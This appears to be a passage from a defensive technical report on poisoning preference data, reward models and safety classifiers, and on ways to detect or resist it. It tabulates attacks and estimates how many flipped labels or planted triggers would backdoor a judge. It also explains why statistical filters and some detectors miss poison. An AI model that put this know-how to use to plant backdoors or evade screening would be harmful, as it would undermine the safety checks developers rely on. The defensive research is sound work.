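| Tong and colleagues, safety classifier | Alters training data | – | 10% | Passes 83% of harmful prompts, up from 45% |
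| Tong and colleagues, LLM judge | Chooses samples and alters text and scores | About 1,000 | 1% | Gives 81% of answers with the trigger the top score |
| Tong and colleagues, search reranker | Adds a trigger to passages | 20,000 | 10% | Ranks the attacker's document first for 96.9% of queries |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Adds a trigger and reverses labels | 212 | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 73% to 42.5% |
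| Rando and Tramèr, policy trained with PPO | Adds a trigger and reverses labels | About 2,100 | 5% | Answers become clearly more harmful after the trigger |
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | Sees all pairs and flips chosen labels | About 90 | 0.3% | Promotes or demotes a chosen answer with 100% success |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, reward models | Adds pairs | 2,000 or 3,500 | 4.6% or 1% | Prefers answers with a chosen subject in 88% or 90% of comparisons |
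| Duan and colleagues, image reward model | Adds altered pictures | About 390 | 3% | Generator adds glasses to 73–83% of test pictures |
| Carlini and colleagues, image filter | Replaces images at web addresses | 1,000 per chosen picture | 0.00025% | Blocks about 90% of the chosen pictures |
| Entezami and Naseh, reward models | Reverses all labels on one topic | About 1,550 | 25% | Accuracy falls by 3 to 7 percentage points |
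| Wang and colleagues, reward model | Sees all pairs and flips chosen labels | About 16,500 | 5% | Policy's answers become 36% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues, reward model | Sees all pairs and flips chosen labels | About 5,600 | 3.5% | Policy's answers become 27% longer |
| Nelson and colleagues, spam filter | Adds long emails labeled as spam | – | 1% | Misclassifies 36% of legitimate mail |
| Hillel and colleagues, policy without a judge | Rates answers | 200 | 10% | Chooses the false option 65% of the time, up from 5% |
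| Pathmanathan and colleagues, policy trained with DPO | Adds a trigger and reverses chosen labels | About 210 | 0.5% | Mean harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 with random pairs |
| Fu and colleagues, policies trained with DPO | Alters preference pairs | – | 3% | Trigger raises mentions of a target by less than 1 to 82 points |
| Dutta and colleagues, policy trained with DPO | Adds angry messages and reverses labels | – | 1% | Answers 72% of violent requests with new angry messages harmfully |
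| Oyarhoseini and colleagues, leaderboard | Flips chosen votes | 3 | 0.005% | Changes the top model |

Most rows show an amount of poisoned data that worked, but the minimum may be much lower. Tong and colleagues used 10%, for example, but 1% might also have compromised their safety classifier.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the attack's goal. Clean data does little to counteract an attack that uses a trigger. Without a trigger, promoting one answer took about 90 flipped labels, while changing the length of answers in general took thousands.

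An attack with more poisoned samples can still have a smaller poisoned share if its dataset is larger. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 poisoned pairs were a larger share of one dataset than 3,500 were of another, yet the reward models learned the false preference about equally well. The datasets also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs was responsible for the effect.

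Access can matter more than either, as Tong and colleagues' tests of full and minimal access showed.

### An estimate for 40,000 preference pairs

To estimate the risk to a dataset, a defender should first choose which damage to prevent, then count the clean pairs that would counteract it. For the 40,000-pair example, the results above suggest these amounts of poisoned data.

| Attacker's goal | Poisoned pairs | Share | Basis |
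|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the general preference for concise answers | More than 10,000 flips | 25% | The Bradley-Terry calculation |
| Make a policy's answers noticeably longer | About 2,000 flips | 5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Control the score of a name found in only 40 pairs | Up to 40 flips | 0.1% | The number of pairs with the name |
| Promote one answer that has many near-copies | 90 to 120 flips | 0.2–0.3% | Wu and colleagues |
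| Make the reward model err after a trigger | 30 to 200 for a partial effect, about 2,000 for a nearly complete one | 0.1–0.5%, or 5% | Bowers and colleagues; Rando and Tramèr |
| Make a policy trained with PPO harmful after a trigger | 1,200 to 2,000 | 3–5% | Rando and Tramèr |

An attacker who can only add pairs needs twice as many to reverse the general preference as one who can flip existing labels, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. Concise answers win 30,000 of the 40,000 comparisons, so the attacker would have to add more than 20,000 pairs.

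The figure of 30 pairs for a trigger is the least certain. It comes from a safety classifier, and Rando and Tramèr did not test a reward model with fewer than 212. Honest preference labels are also noisier than classifier labels, which could make a reward model easier or harder to poison. A cautious defender should plan for 30.

At this size, it makes little difference whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset, because several of the experiments used similar amounts of data. Scaling Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisoned pairs by share gives 200. In a dataset of 400,000 pairs, however, the same attack would take 212 poisoned pairs if the number matters and about 2,000 if the share does.

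Developers can narrow the range with a trial on a private copy of their data. They would plant a meaningless trigger word in 10, 30, 100 and 300 pairs with false labels about something harmless, such as answer length, and train several reward models at each level. They would then repeat the trial with half the clean pairs. If the same number of planted pairs still has about the same effect, the number matters more than their share of the data.

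If 70 annotators divided the 40,000 pairs equally, each would label about 570. By the estimate above, that would be enough for a single malicious annotator who also wrote the prompts to plant a trigger that partly reversed the reward model's preferences.

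## Screening the data before training

An annotator who labels 570 pairs and also writes the prompts can plant a trigger because one person controls the text, the labels and enough of the data. Developers should remove each of these forms of control before searching for bad samples, because the methods for detecting poisoned pairs miss many of them and flag many honest ones. The table lists the steps in order.

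| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict and log write access | Edits to stored data | False labels from people whose job is to label | A second approval for each change, and someone to read the log |
| 2. Record the origin of every sample | Nothing by itself, but one bad sample leads to others from the same source | Attackers with several accounts | Little for new data; often impossible for old data |
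| 3. Have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers | Triggers from a single annotator | Attacks that only flip labels | Two people for each pair |
| 4. Cap each contributor's share | Large numbers of false labels from a few people | Small attacks, and attackers with many accounts | More annotators to recruit and train |
| 5. Keep reward model data apart from policy data | Attacks that need to poison both | Attacks that reward something the policy already does | A second dataset |
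| 6. Read a random sample | Widespread poisoning | A few dozen poisoned pairs | About 25 hours for 500 pairs, at three minutes each |
| 7. Search for suspicious samples | Labels that conflict with trusted examples | Poison that resembles honest data | Computation, trusted examples and many hours of reading |

### Access and origin

Annotators should be able to submit a label but not change it afterwards, and a second person should approve every edit to the stored dataset. A log should record the old value, the new value and who or what made the change. The same rules should apply to scripts, since one faulty or malicious script can relabel thousands of pairs in a single run.

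Limiting who can read the data also helps, because some attacks, such as RankPoison, need to compare all the preference pairs. But secrecy is a weak defense on its own, since the attacks on robot and game data weakened only gradually as the attacker saw less of the data.

Access controls cannot detect a false label from a legitimate account. Wu and colleagues point out that malware on the account owner's device could submit false comparisons in the owner's name.

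For each pair, the record of origin should list the prompt's author, the model that wrote each answer, the annotator, the date and the version of the labeling instructions. For a synthetic sample, it should also link to the rule or reported jailbreak the sample came from. These records narrow the search when a reviewer finds a problem. If one of 70 annotators planted 40 poisoned pairs, a reviewer who finds one of them can read that annotator's 570 pairs instead of all 40,000.

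Developers can't trace labels to individual people in some public datasets. For example, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Baumgärtner and colleagues used, takes its labels from total votes on Reddit. The safest course is to treat such a dataset as the work of a single contributor and cap its share of the training data accordingly.

### Rules for annotators

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the attacker writes a prompt containing a trigger and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attack becomes much harder if one person writes the prompt and another, chosen at random, compares the answers, even when annotators work together.

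Suppose 2 of the 70 annotators are accomplices, and each adds a trigger to all 570 prompts they write. Each prompt goes to a random annotator other than its author, so the other accomplice receives about 1 in 69 of them. Only about 17 of the 1,140 prompts with the trigger therefore get a false label. Honest annotators label the rest, and their labels teach the reward model that the trigger makes no difference. To make most of the labels false, the attackers would have to control most of the annotators who rank answers.

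This rule does not stop an attack that only flips labels. It also works less well for some data, because a second person may not know what the writer of a question wanted.

Limiting how many pairs each annotator labels also limits how many labels an attacker can flip. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators who each label a small part of the data. With a cap of 100 pairs, the dataset would need 400 annotators instead of 70. If the developer assigns pairs at random, an attacker who labels 100 of them has about a 10% chance of receiving any of the 40 pairs that name a small company. The attacker could still flip 100 labels on other subjects, so a cap doesn't rule out every small attack.

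Wu and colleagues also recommend getting several labels for each pair and taking the majority. With three labels per pair, a lone attacker is always in the minority among honest people who agree, but honest people often disagree. If they pick the better answer 75% of the time, the attacker gets the worse one recorded whenever at least one of the other two picks it:

1 − 0.75² = 44%

Three honest annotators would record the worse answer 16% of the time. If the instructions are clear enough for honest annotators to be right 95% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about 10% of cases. Using three annotators means the developer pays for three times as many labels.

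Developers can also reward honest work by mixing in check pairs, which an expert has already judged, and paying a bonus for correct answers on them. This should discourage careless work, but it does less to deter someone who lies about a single subject. If 5% of the pairs are checks, and an attacker falsifies 40 of 570 labels without knowing which pairs are checks, about two of the false labels will fall on checks. An honest annotator who gets 7% of the checks wrong would miss just as many. The checks are more useful if most of them cover the subjects where a false label would do the most harm.

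### Separate data for the reward model and the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the policy's data. They suggest this because a clean reward model rarely chose the poisoned policies' answers about the attacker's subject until most answers mentioned that subject.

Their evidence is indirect because they asked the clean model to choose among existing answers but did not train the policy on its choices. The experiment therefore does not show how several rounds of training would have changed the policy. The protection probably varies between datasets, because even clean reward models favoured answers with the subject much more often on the Reddit data than on the other dataset.

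The two datasets need different contributors, and preferably different people in charge of them. Splitting one file at random does not provide this protection, because if the file contains 40 poisoned pairs, each half will have about 20.

### What a random review can find

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 40 of 40,000 pairs, or 0.1%. The chance that a random sample of 500 contains at least one is

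1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

| Pairs read | Chance of at least one poisoned pair | Poisoned pairs in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned pair. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one among 500 falls to 22%. Even a successful review of 3,000 pairs leaves about 37 poisoned pairs in the dataset, so the review is mainly useful for detecting that there is a problem. If there are good records of where each pair came from, the developer may be able to trace the rest from a single poisoned pair.

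An automatic detector can narrow the search. One that catches 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones would flag

0.90 × 40 + 0.04 × 39,960 = 36 + 1,598 = 1,634 pairs

Only about 2% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. Reading all of them would take about 82 hours at three minutes each. Discarding them unread would lose 4% of the honest data, probably including many unusual examples that the reward model needs. Either way, the four poisoned pairs that the detector missed would remain. Few detectors for preference data have been nearly this accurate.

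### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. To find harmful pairs, a developer measures the effect on a validation set, a small collection of examples with trusted labels:

influence of a pair = −(gradient of the validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

A gradient gives how much a loss would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. The Hessian, H, measures how quickly the training loss's gradient changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move. A positive result means the pair makes the model worse on the validation set.

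If a model has one parameter and the pair's gradient is −0.8, training on the pair pushes the parameter up. If the validation gradient is 0.5, raising the parameter increases the validation loss. With H equal to 2, the influence is −(0.5 × −0.8)/2 = 0.2, which is positive, so the pair is harmful.

A full calculation is infeasible for a large reward model because the Hessian, H, is too big. With 42 million trainable parameters, it would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

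They tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 15,000 pairs. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers in one test, and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in the other. The table shows the chance that each method ranked a randomly chosen biased pair above a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Bias | Influence function | Other scoring methods |
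|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 80% | About 60% |
| Flattering answers | 71% | About 60% |

The method also did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team asked to pick the more helpful answer in each pair.

It also found errors in the original dataset, without any added flips. People checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find more than three times as many errors by starting with the most harmful scores than by checking pairs at random.

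The result depends heavily on the validation set. For the first test, the team chose 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short, so that a preference for long answers would cause errors. As few as 50 well-chosen examples were enough, but using examples from a different dataset reduced the 80% figure to 62%. A defender who does not know what an attacker wants would have to guess which examples to include. If the attacker uses a trigger that never appears in the validation set, the poisoned pairs may have almost no effect on the validation loss, and the method would probably rank them as harmless.

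Honest errors are also far more common than poison. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. At that rate, a dataset of 40,000 pairs would contain 8,000 to 16,000 bad labels, and 40 poisoned ones could easily be missed among them. The paper's experiment used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, a one-billion-parameter model and 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst scores improved accuracy by at most 1.5%, which could have been due to chance.

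Influence scores can also change from one training run to the next, because the model sees its examples in a different order each time. To address this, *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures at many points during training how a batch of examples would affect the model's performance on a test question, with and without the suspected example. The more clearly the two sets of measurements differ, the higher the score. An older method, LESS, compares only the averages and can miss an example that occasionally has a large effect.

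One test of f-INE and LESS used chatbot fine-tuning data containing 50 planted examples with a negative slant on a political subject. When the subject was Joe Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of the planted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, while LESS placed 44% there. Of these influence tests, this one most resembles a deliberate attack, but the researchers already knew the subject and used questions about it to calculate the scores. Even if f-INE did equally well on the 40,000 pairs, a reviewer would have to read 8,000 of them to find about 24 of the 40 poisoned ones.

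### Scoring pairs by a reward model's internal features

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad labels by examining a reward model's internal calculations, which are long lists of numbers that mean little to a person. A second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each feature tends to have one recognisable meaning, such as discriminatory content or a refusal to help with something harmful.

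SAFER uses these features to score preference pairs:

1. It measures how strongly each of 16,384 features appears in the preferred answers and in the rejected ones. The features with the largest differences are candidates.
2. GPT-4o rates how relevant each candidate is to safety, from 1 to 5. SAFER keeps those with a 5, which left 32 features. In a separate check, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people for more than 80% of features.
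3. For each answer, SAFER adds up the safe features, subtracts the unsafe ones and divides by the answer's length.
4. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's result.

A low score means the label favours the answer that shows less sign of safe behaviour. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs from a dataset of about 102,000 and trained new reward models with one and three billion parameters. They also tried flipping the labels on the highest-scoring pairs to see whether an attacker could use the method. The table shows the models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench.

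| Change to the data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Random 4% removed | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 4% removed | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Random 5% flipped | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Highest-scoring 0.5% flipped | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| Highest-scoring 5% flipped | 71.8 | 75.1 |

Removing the lowest-scoring pairs helped a little, but removing more than 4% didn't help further. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering also discards rare but informative cases.

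The attack had a much larger effect than the cleaning. About 510 well-chosen flips did more damage than 5,100 random ones, and the models' scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed. A developer should therefore keep such scores as private as the data.

The cleaning tests used ordinary data with no planted poison, but the formula suggests how SAFER might work against an attack. Flipping a label swaps the two answers, which reverses the sign of the score. The pairs that do the most damage when flipped would therefore have the lowest scores, provided the developer calculates the scores with a reward model trained on trusted data. Pairs that reward harmful answers after a trigger might also score low. SAFER would probably miss a false preference for one company's products, because its 32 features measure only safety.

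### Why statistical filters fail

Standard defenses against poisoning assume that poisoned samples stand out. Wu and colleagues tested three of these defenses against their attack on the harmlessness data, in which about 90 of 30,000 labels were false.

- **Spectral filtering** represents each pair as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the lists vary most, and removes the pairs farthest out in that direction.
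- **Loss filtering** trains a reward model, removes the pairs it fits worst, and trains again. The team removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real defender would not know.
- **ALIBI** adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it, which reduces the effect of any single label.

None of the methods tested made much difference, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The team did not test Meta-Sift, which extracts a clean subset of the data, because it was impractical for a model of this size. The result comes from a single run.

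Loss filtering removed about 135 pairs, but a typical reward model disagrees with a quarter of honest labels, or about 7,500 of 30,000, which helps explain why the filtering failed. The false labels were also on similar answers and all pointed the same way, so the model could learn them easily and might not have given them a high loss. Spectral filtering has a different weakness. Flipping a label only changes which answer counts as the winner, so a flipped pair may look much like an honest one.

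ALIBI worked better on other data. On the Amazon ratings with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the promotion attack's success rate from 100% to about 60%, and the demotion attack's to about 40%. It also helped with two of the three simulated robots.

Attackers who write new answers can make them resemble clean ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues discarded any rewritten answer more than one and a half times as long as the original. The rest were so similar to the originals in meaning and wording that the team expects anomaly detection and clustering to have difficulty finding them. The team did not run a detector, however, and a simpler check might have worked. All 2,000 pairs added to the smaller dataset mentioned the same company or group, so that name would appear in more than 4% of the dataset's pairs. Counting names would expose this attack, but not one that promotes an idea in many different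 words.

Direct tests on image reward models were also discouraging. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applied statistical detectors to BadReward, the clean-label attack that taught a reward model to favour glasses. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the two detectors that used the reward model's own scores caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs. Other detectors caught fewer than random selection would have. If the better detector did equally well on the 40,000 pairs, it would flag about 2,000, of which three would be poisoned, compared with two in a random sample of the same size.

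There is also a mathematical limit to one type of spectral detection. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied kernel regression, which serves as an exact model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds a tight cluster of samples with false labels, and the defender looks for an input where the model's loss curves unusually sharply in one direction. For a common type of kernel, Granziol proved that

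size of the spectral trace = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (effect on the prediction)²

Here r is the distance between the poisoned samples and the input the attacker wants to affect, and ℓ is roughly how far the influence of one training example extends. The table gives the values for ℓ = 1, with the largest possible effect set to 1.

| Distance r | Effect on the prediction | Spectral trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
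| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | Almost 1 | 0.0001 |

As the distance shrinks, the attack keeps its full effect while the trace disappears. Training may create this situation in real neural networks, because it pulls examples with the same label close together inside the network. In Granziol's experiments on image classifiers, attacks became effective at poisoning rates too low for the trace to be visible.

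The proof covers only tests of how the loss curves around an input. It does not rule out finding such poison in other ways, including by having a person read the labels or by using the spectral filter that Wu and colleagues used. The gap between the poison's effect and the trace it leaves does not occur in a linear model. Granziol did not test reward models.

### Screening generated data

When a language model writes the training samples, developers can screen its inputs. The attack on rapid response hid instructions in reported jailbreaks, so Huang and colleagues had a small Gemini model inspect each report before passing it to the model that writes variants. They tested this screening on 300 ordinary jailbreaks and on 18 manipulated ones for each of seven versions of the attack. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the manipulated ones. For the version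 aimed at programming tasks, it missed 24.1%.

In the main experiment, 18 of 900 reports were manipulated. At these rates, the inspector would catch about 16 of them and flag about 34 honest reports. The two it missed would produce six or seven poisoned samples instead of 60, though Huang and colleagues did not measure how much harm so few samples would do. Reading the 50 flagged reports would take a person much less work than searching a preference dataset.

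Developers should discard a manipulated report or have a person rewrite it, because automatic cleaning worked badly. When the inspector tried to remove the hidden instructions, it deleted the entire text in 35% of cases and left traces of the attack in 56%.

The other defense was to replace the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions inside the text it processes. With SecAlign, the attack on professional law produced a false positive rate of zero instead of 98%. This was the only attack the team tried against SecAlign. A model specialised in this way may write less useful variants than the best general models.

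Huang and colleagues warn against relying on either result. Their hidden instructions were fixed and written by hand, but an adaptive attacker would keep changing them until some got through. They cite several recent papers in which adaptive attacks broke SecAlign and similar detectors.

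## Testing and repairing a judge after training

Screening will probably miss some poisoned samples, especially if there are only a few dozen. Developers can limit how much a judge learns from those samples, then test the trained judge and repair or replace it if they find damage.

### Correcting for random label flips

If annotators reverse a known share e of the labels at random, developers can adjust the training loss to compensate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed this loss for each preference pair:

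corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Suppose e is 10% and the model scores answer A two points above answer B, so a label for A has a loss of 0.13 and a label for B a loss of 2.13. If A is truly better, the record shows A 90% of the time, with a corrected loss of −0.12, and B 10% of the time, with a corrected loss of 2.38. The average is

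0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13

The correction fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If an answer wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, the corrected loss fits the share (q − e) / (1 − 2e). The table applies this formula to the dataset of 40,000 pairs, with e set to 10%. It assumes that honest annotators would choose the small company's answer in half of the 40 pairs that name the company.

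| Comparisons | Honest share | Recorded share | Share fitted by the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise against long-winded answers, 10% flipped at random | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Answers naming the company, 12 of 40 labels flipped in its favour | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Answers naming the company, 19 of 40 labels flipped in its favour | 50% | 97.5% | Over 100%, so the gap in scores grows without limit |

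The formula assumes the same flip rate for every kind of pair, so it treats one-sided labels as a strong honest preference weakened by noise, and strengthens that preference further. Setting e to the true flip rate for the whole dataset would not help, because at about 0.05% (19 flips in 40,000 labels) the correction would do almost nothing.

The method works well against random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on pairs of film reviews, trained reward models on the pairs, and used the models to train policies to write positive reviews. The policies' average positivity score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected one, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The correction requires roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data for the same accuracy, where e is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%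 the denominator is zero, because the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

A more cautious loss adds the reversed-label term instead of subtracting it. This would reduce the false 97.5% preference to 88%, but would also weaken the genuine 75% preference to 70% even if nobody had flipped any labels. This loss scored 0.87 in the film-review test, worse than the corrected loss.

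### Removing the most influential pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, addresses the case where an attacker chooses which labels to flip. In the simplified form of DPO, flipping the label on a pair of answers shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. The size of this shift, called the pair's impact, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker could have flipped. A gentler version gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

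The paper guarantees that, whichever K labels the attacker flips, the average gradient on the remaining data differs from the clean one by at most

(K × s + T) / N + K × s / (N − K)

Here N is the number of pairs, T is the total impact of the removed pairs, and s is the greatest impact among those that remain. The term divided by N accounts for the honest information lost by removing pairs, and the term divided by N − K accounts for the false labels that survive. From this, the paper derives limits on how far the trained weights and the policy can move, however long training lasts.

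The guarantee requires fixed features, a correct upper limit on the number of flips, and training that stays within a bounded distance of the starting weights. It is also weaker than it looks, because even with no defense, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most T/N, which is less than the formula allows. A version that uses the actual effect of removing the pairs can give a lower limit, but the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

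Those experiments used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the labels with the greatest impact, the trained policy was at a distance of 0.155 from one trained on clean data. Removing pairs reduced that distance to 0.018, and the gentler version reduced it to 0.064. This was the best possible case for the defense, because the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that the defense removes. Against an attack aimed at a chosen policy, the team also penalised movement away from the starting weights. The penalty alone gave a distance of 0.130, and removing pairs as well lowered it to 0.118.

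When the attacker flipped fewer labels, losing honest data and applying the penalty could do more harm than the attack. So the method offers little protection against an attacker who flips 40 labels about one company, unless the mislabeled pairs have unusually high impact.

### Training several reward models on separate data

Developers can also train several reward models on separate parts of the data and combine their scores. Suppose three models compare an answer that names the small company with an equally good one that does not. Two clean models give score gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, and a poisoned one gives 3.66. The average gap is 1.22, but the median is 0.1. One poisoned model cannot push the median outside the range of the two clean models' gaps.

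When dividing the data among the models, the developer should keep each annotator's work together, because a random split would give every model some of the poisoned pairs. If one annotator produced all of those pairs, only one model learns the backdoor. The models should preferably also start from different base models, because a fault in a shared base would affect every score.

Splitting the training data among three models triples the computation needed for scoring and makes each model less accurate, since it learns from only a third of the data. Researchers do not seem to have published any test of this kind of ensemble against poisoned preferences, so it is unknown how much the ensemble helps.

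### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol, who showed that some poison leaves almost no spectral trace, also studied a way to weaken it. The developer minimises

loss + (κ/2) × (length of the loss's input gradient)²

The input gradient measures how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Poisoned samples tend to make a model very sensitive to a few kinds of input change, and the penalty reduces that sensitivity.

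Granziol proved for kernel regression that increasing κ always makes the model fit its training data less closely. In experiments on image classifiers, a stronger penalty reduced the attack's success but always lowered accuracy on test images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images did not stop the attack by itself but made the penalty much more effective. A judge of text would need a different version of the penalty, because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Developers could apply the penalty to the numbers that represent words, but Granziol tested only images.

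### Comparing the finished judge with an independent one

Accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor, and jailbreak tests may not either. Bowers and colleagues found that a backdoor sometimes also weakened a classifier against attacks that resembled the trigger. But neither of their poisoned versions of Anthropic's internal classifier did much worse on jailbreak tests, so developers would probably have deployed either one. The tests used fixed sets of attacks, and people looking for weaknesses might have found more.

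Comparing a judge with a second one is more informative if the second was trained on data from different contributors. Sound judges also disagree, so developers should measure disagreement separately for each topic, format and named person, company or product. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 4% of 20,000 prompts in general but on 40% of the 50 prompts about one pathogen. Those 50 prompts raise the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, but they produce 20 disagreements instead of the two expected at the general rate. An expert can read all 20 in about an hour and decide which judge is wrong.

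Developers can test whether a reward model scores answers higher for naming a particular company by taking 100 answers that mention it, replacing its name with a competitor's, and counting how often the original scores higher. If the name made no difference, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of the original scoring higher 65 or more times. A test of 1,000 names would still produce about two such results by chance, so suspicious names need a second test with new answers. Some differences will also be legitimate, because a statement true of one company may be false of another.

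A similar test can look for the Omission Attack by Huang and colleagues. Their Harry Potter version raised the share of harmful requests that passed from 6% to 87%, and with a difference that large, ten requests per concept are enough for a first check. A clean classifier would pass five or more of the ten about once in 6,600 tries, so testing 10,000 concepts, which takes 100,000 classifications, would produce one or two false alarms. The test can miss an attack because the attacker can choose almost any concept, including one that is not on the list.

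### Searching for triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find backdoors in models trained from human feedback. The organisers trained five chatbots based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different trigger. For each chatbot, contestants had to find a short piece of text that would make its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for greater harm. The table adds up the average scores for all five chatbots.

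| Text added to the questions | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's text | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's text | −29.7 |
| Winning team's text | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Twelve teams entered the competition. The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. For one chatbot, the winners found a text that did more harm than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. Finding a harmful input therefore does not prove that it is the attacker's trigger, or that anyone planted it.

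The two best teams relied on help that a real defender rarely has. All five chatbots came from the same base model, and each trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one chatbot's training data, so training changed the numbers representing those tokens more in that chatbot than in the others. By comparing the chatbots, the teams narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of them and 480 for the fifth. They then searched combinations of the remaining tokens, either at random or guided by gradients. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, and had given hints about the triggers.

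A developer who has kept the base model and earlier versions of a judge could try a similar comparison. It would not work if training left the token embeddings unchanged, as some fine-tuning methods do to save compute.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender less help. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including safety classifiers that labeled harmful prompts "safe" when a trigger was present. The defender had the model's weights and knew which misbehaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

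The simplest method worked best. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never found the real one.

These results show that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but finding an unknown trigger is harder. The team put the real trigger on the list and placed it where it had appeared in training. A defender can test each token individually, which takes 3.6 million classifications for 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts. But those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and searching for a longer phrase is impractical without some clue to what it is.

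False alarms were common in some of the classifiers. In one with four billion parameters, 97% of random tokens made harmful prompts pass as safe, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. A classifier that almost any token can fool is unfit for use whether or not someone poisoned it. In another classifier, the trigger ranked only 23rd. The trigger stood out in the classifiers with 1, 12 and 70 billion parameters, where it made 83% to 100% of harmful prompts pass, although a summary table gives at most 70% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Clean classifiers trained on the same data without the poison had no token like it. Developers who can train a matched clean model should therefore run the search on both that model and the suspect one.

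Hughes and colleagues could remove most false alarms by also measuring how each token changed the link between the model's behaviour and its weights. Real triggers weakened this link much more than ordinary jailbreaks did. They developed the measure for chatbots' refusals and tone, so classifiers would need their own version.

Triggers based on meaning were sometimes easier to notice. One model learned to misbehave when a prompt mentioned a certain American politician, but other politicians' names also set off the misbehaviour, up to 97% of the time. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying other names from the same category, without guessing the right one.

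Other detectors examine the weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of added parameters that developers can train instead of the whole model. Its detector separated every poisoned adapter from the clean ones in tests with three model families. The paper did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it. Bowers and colleagues trained their open classifier with such adapters, so the method could work on some judges.

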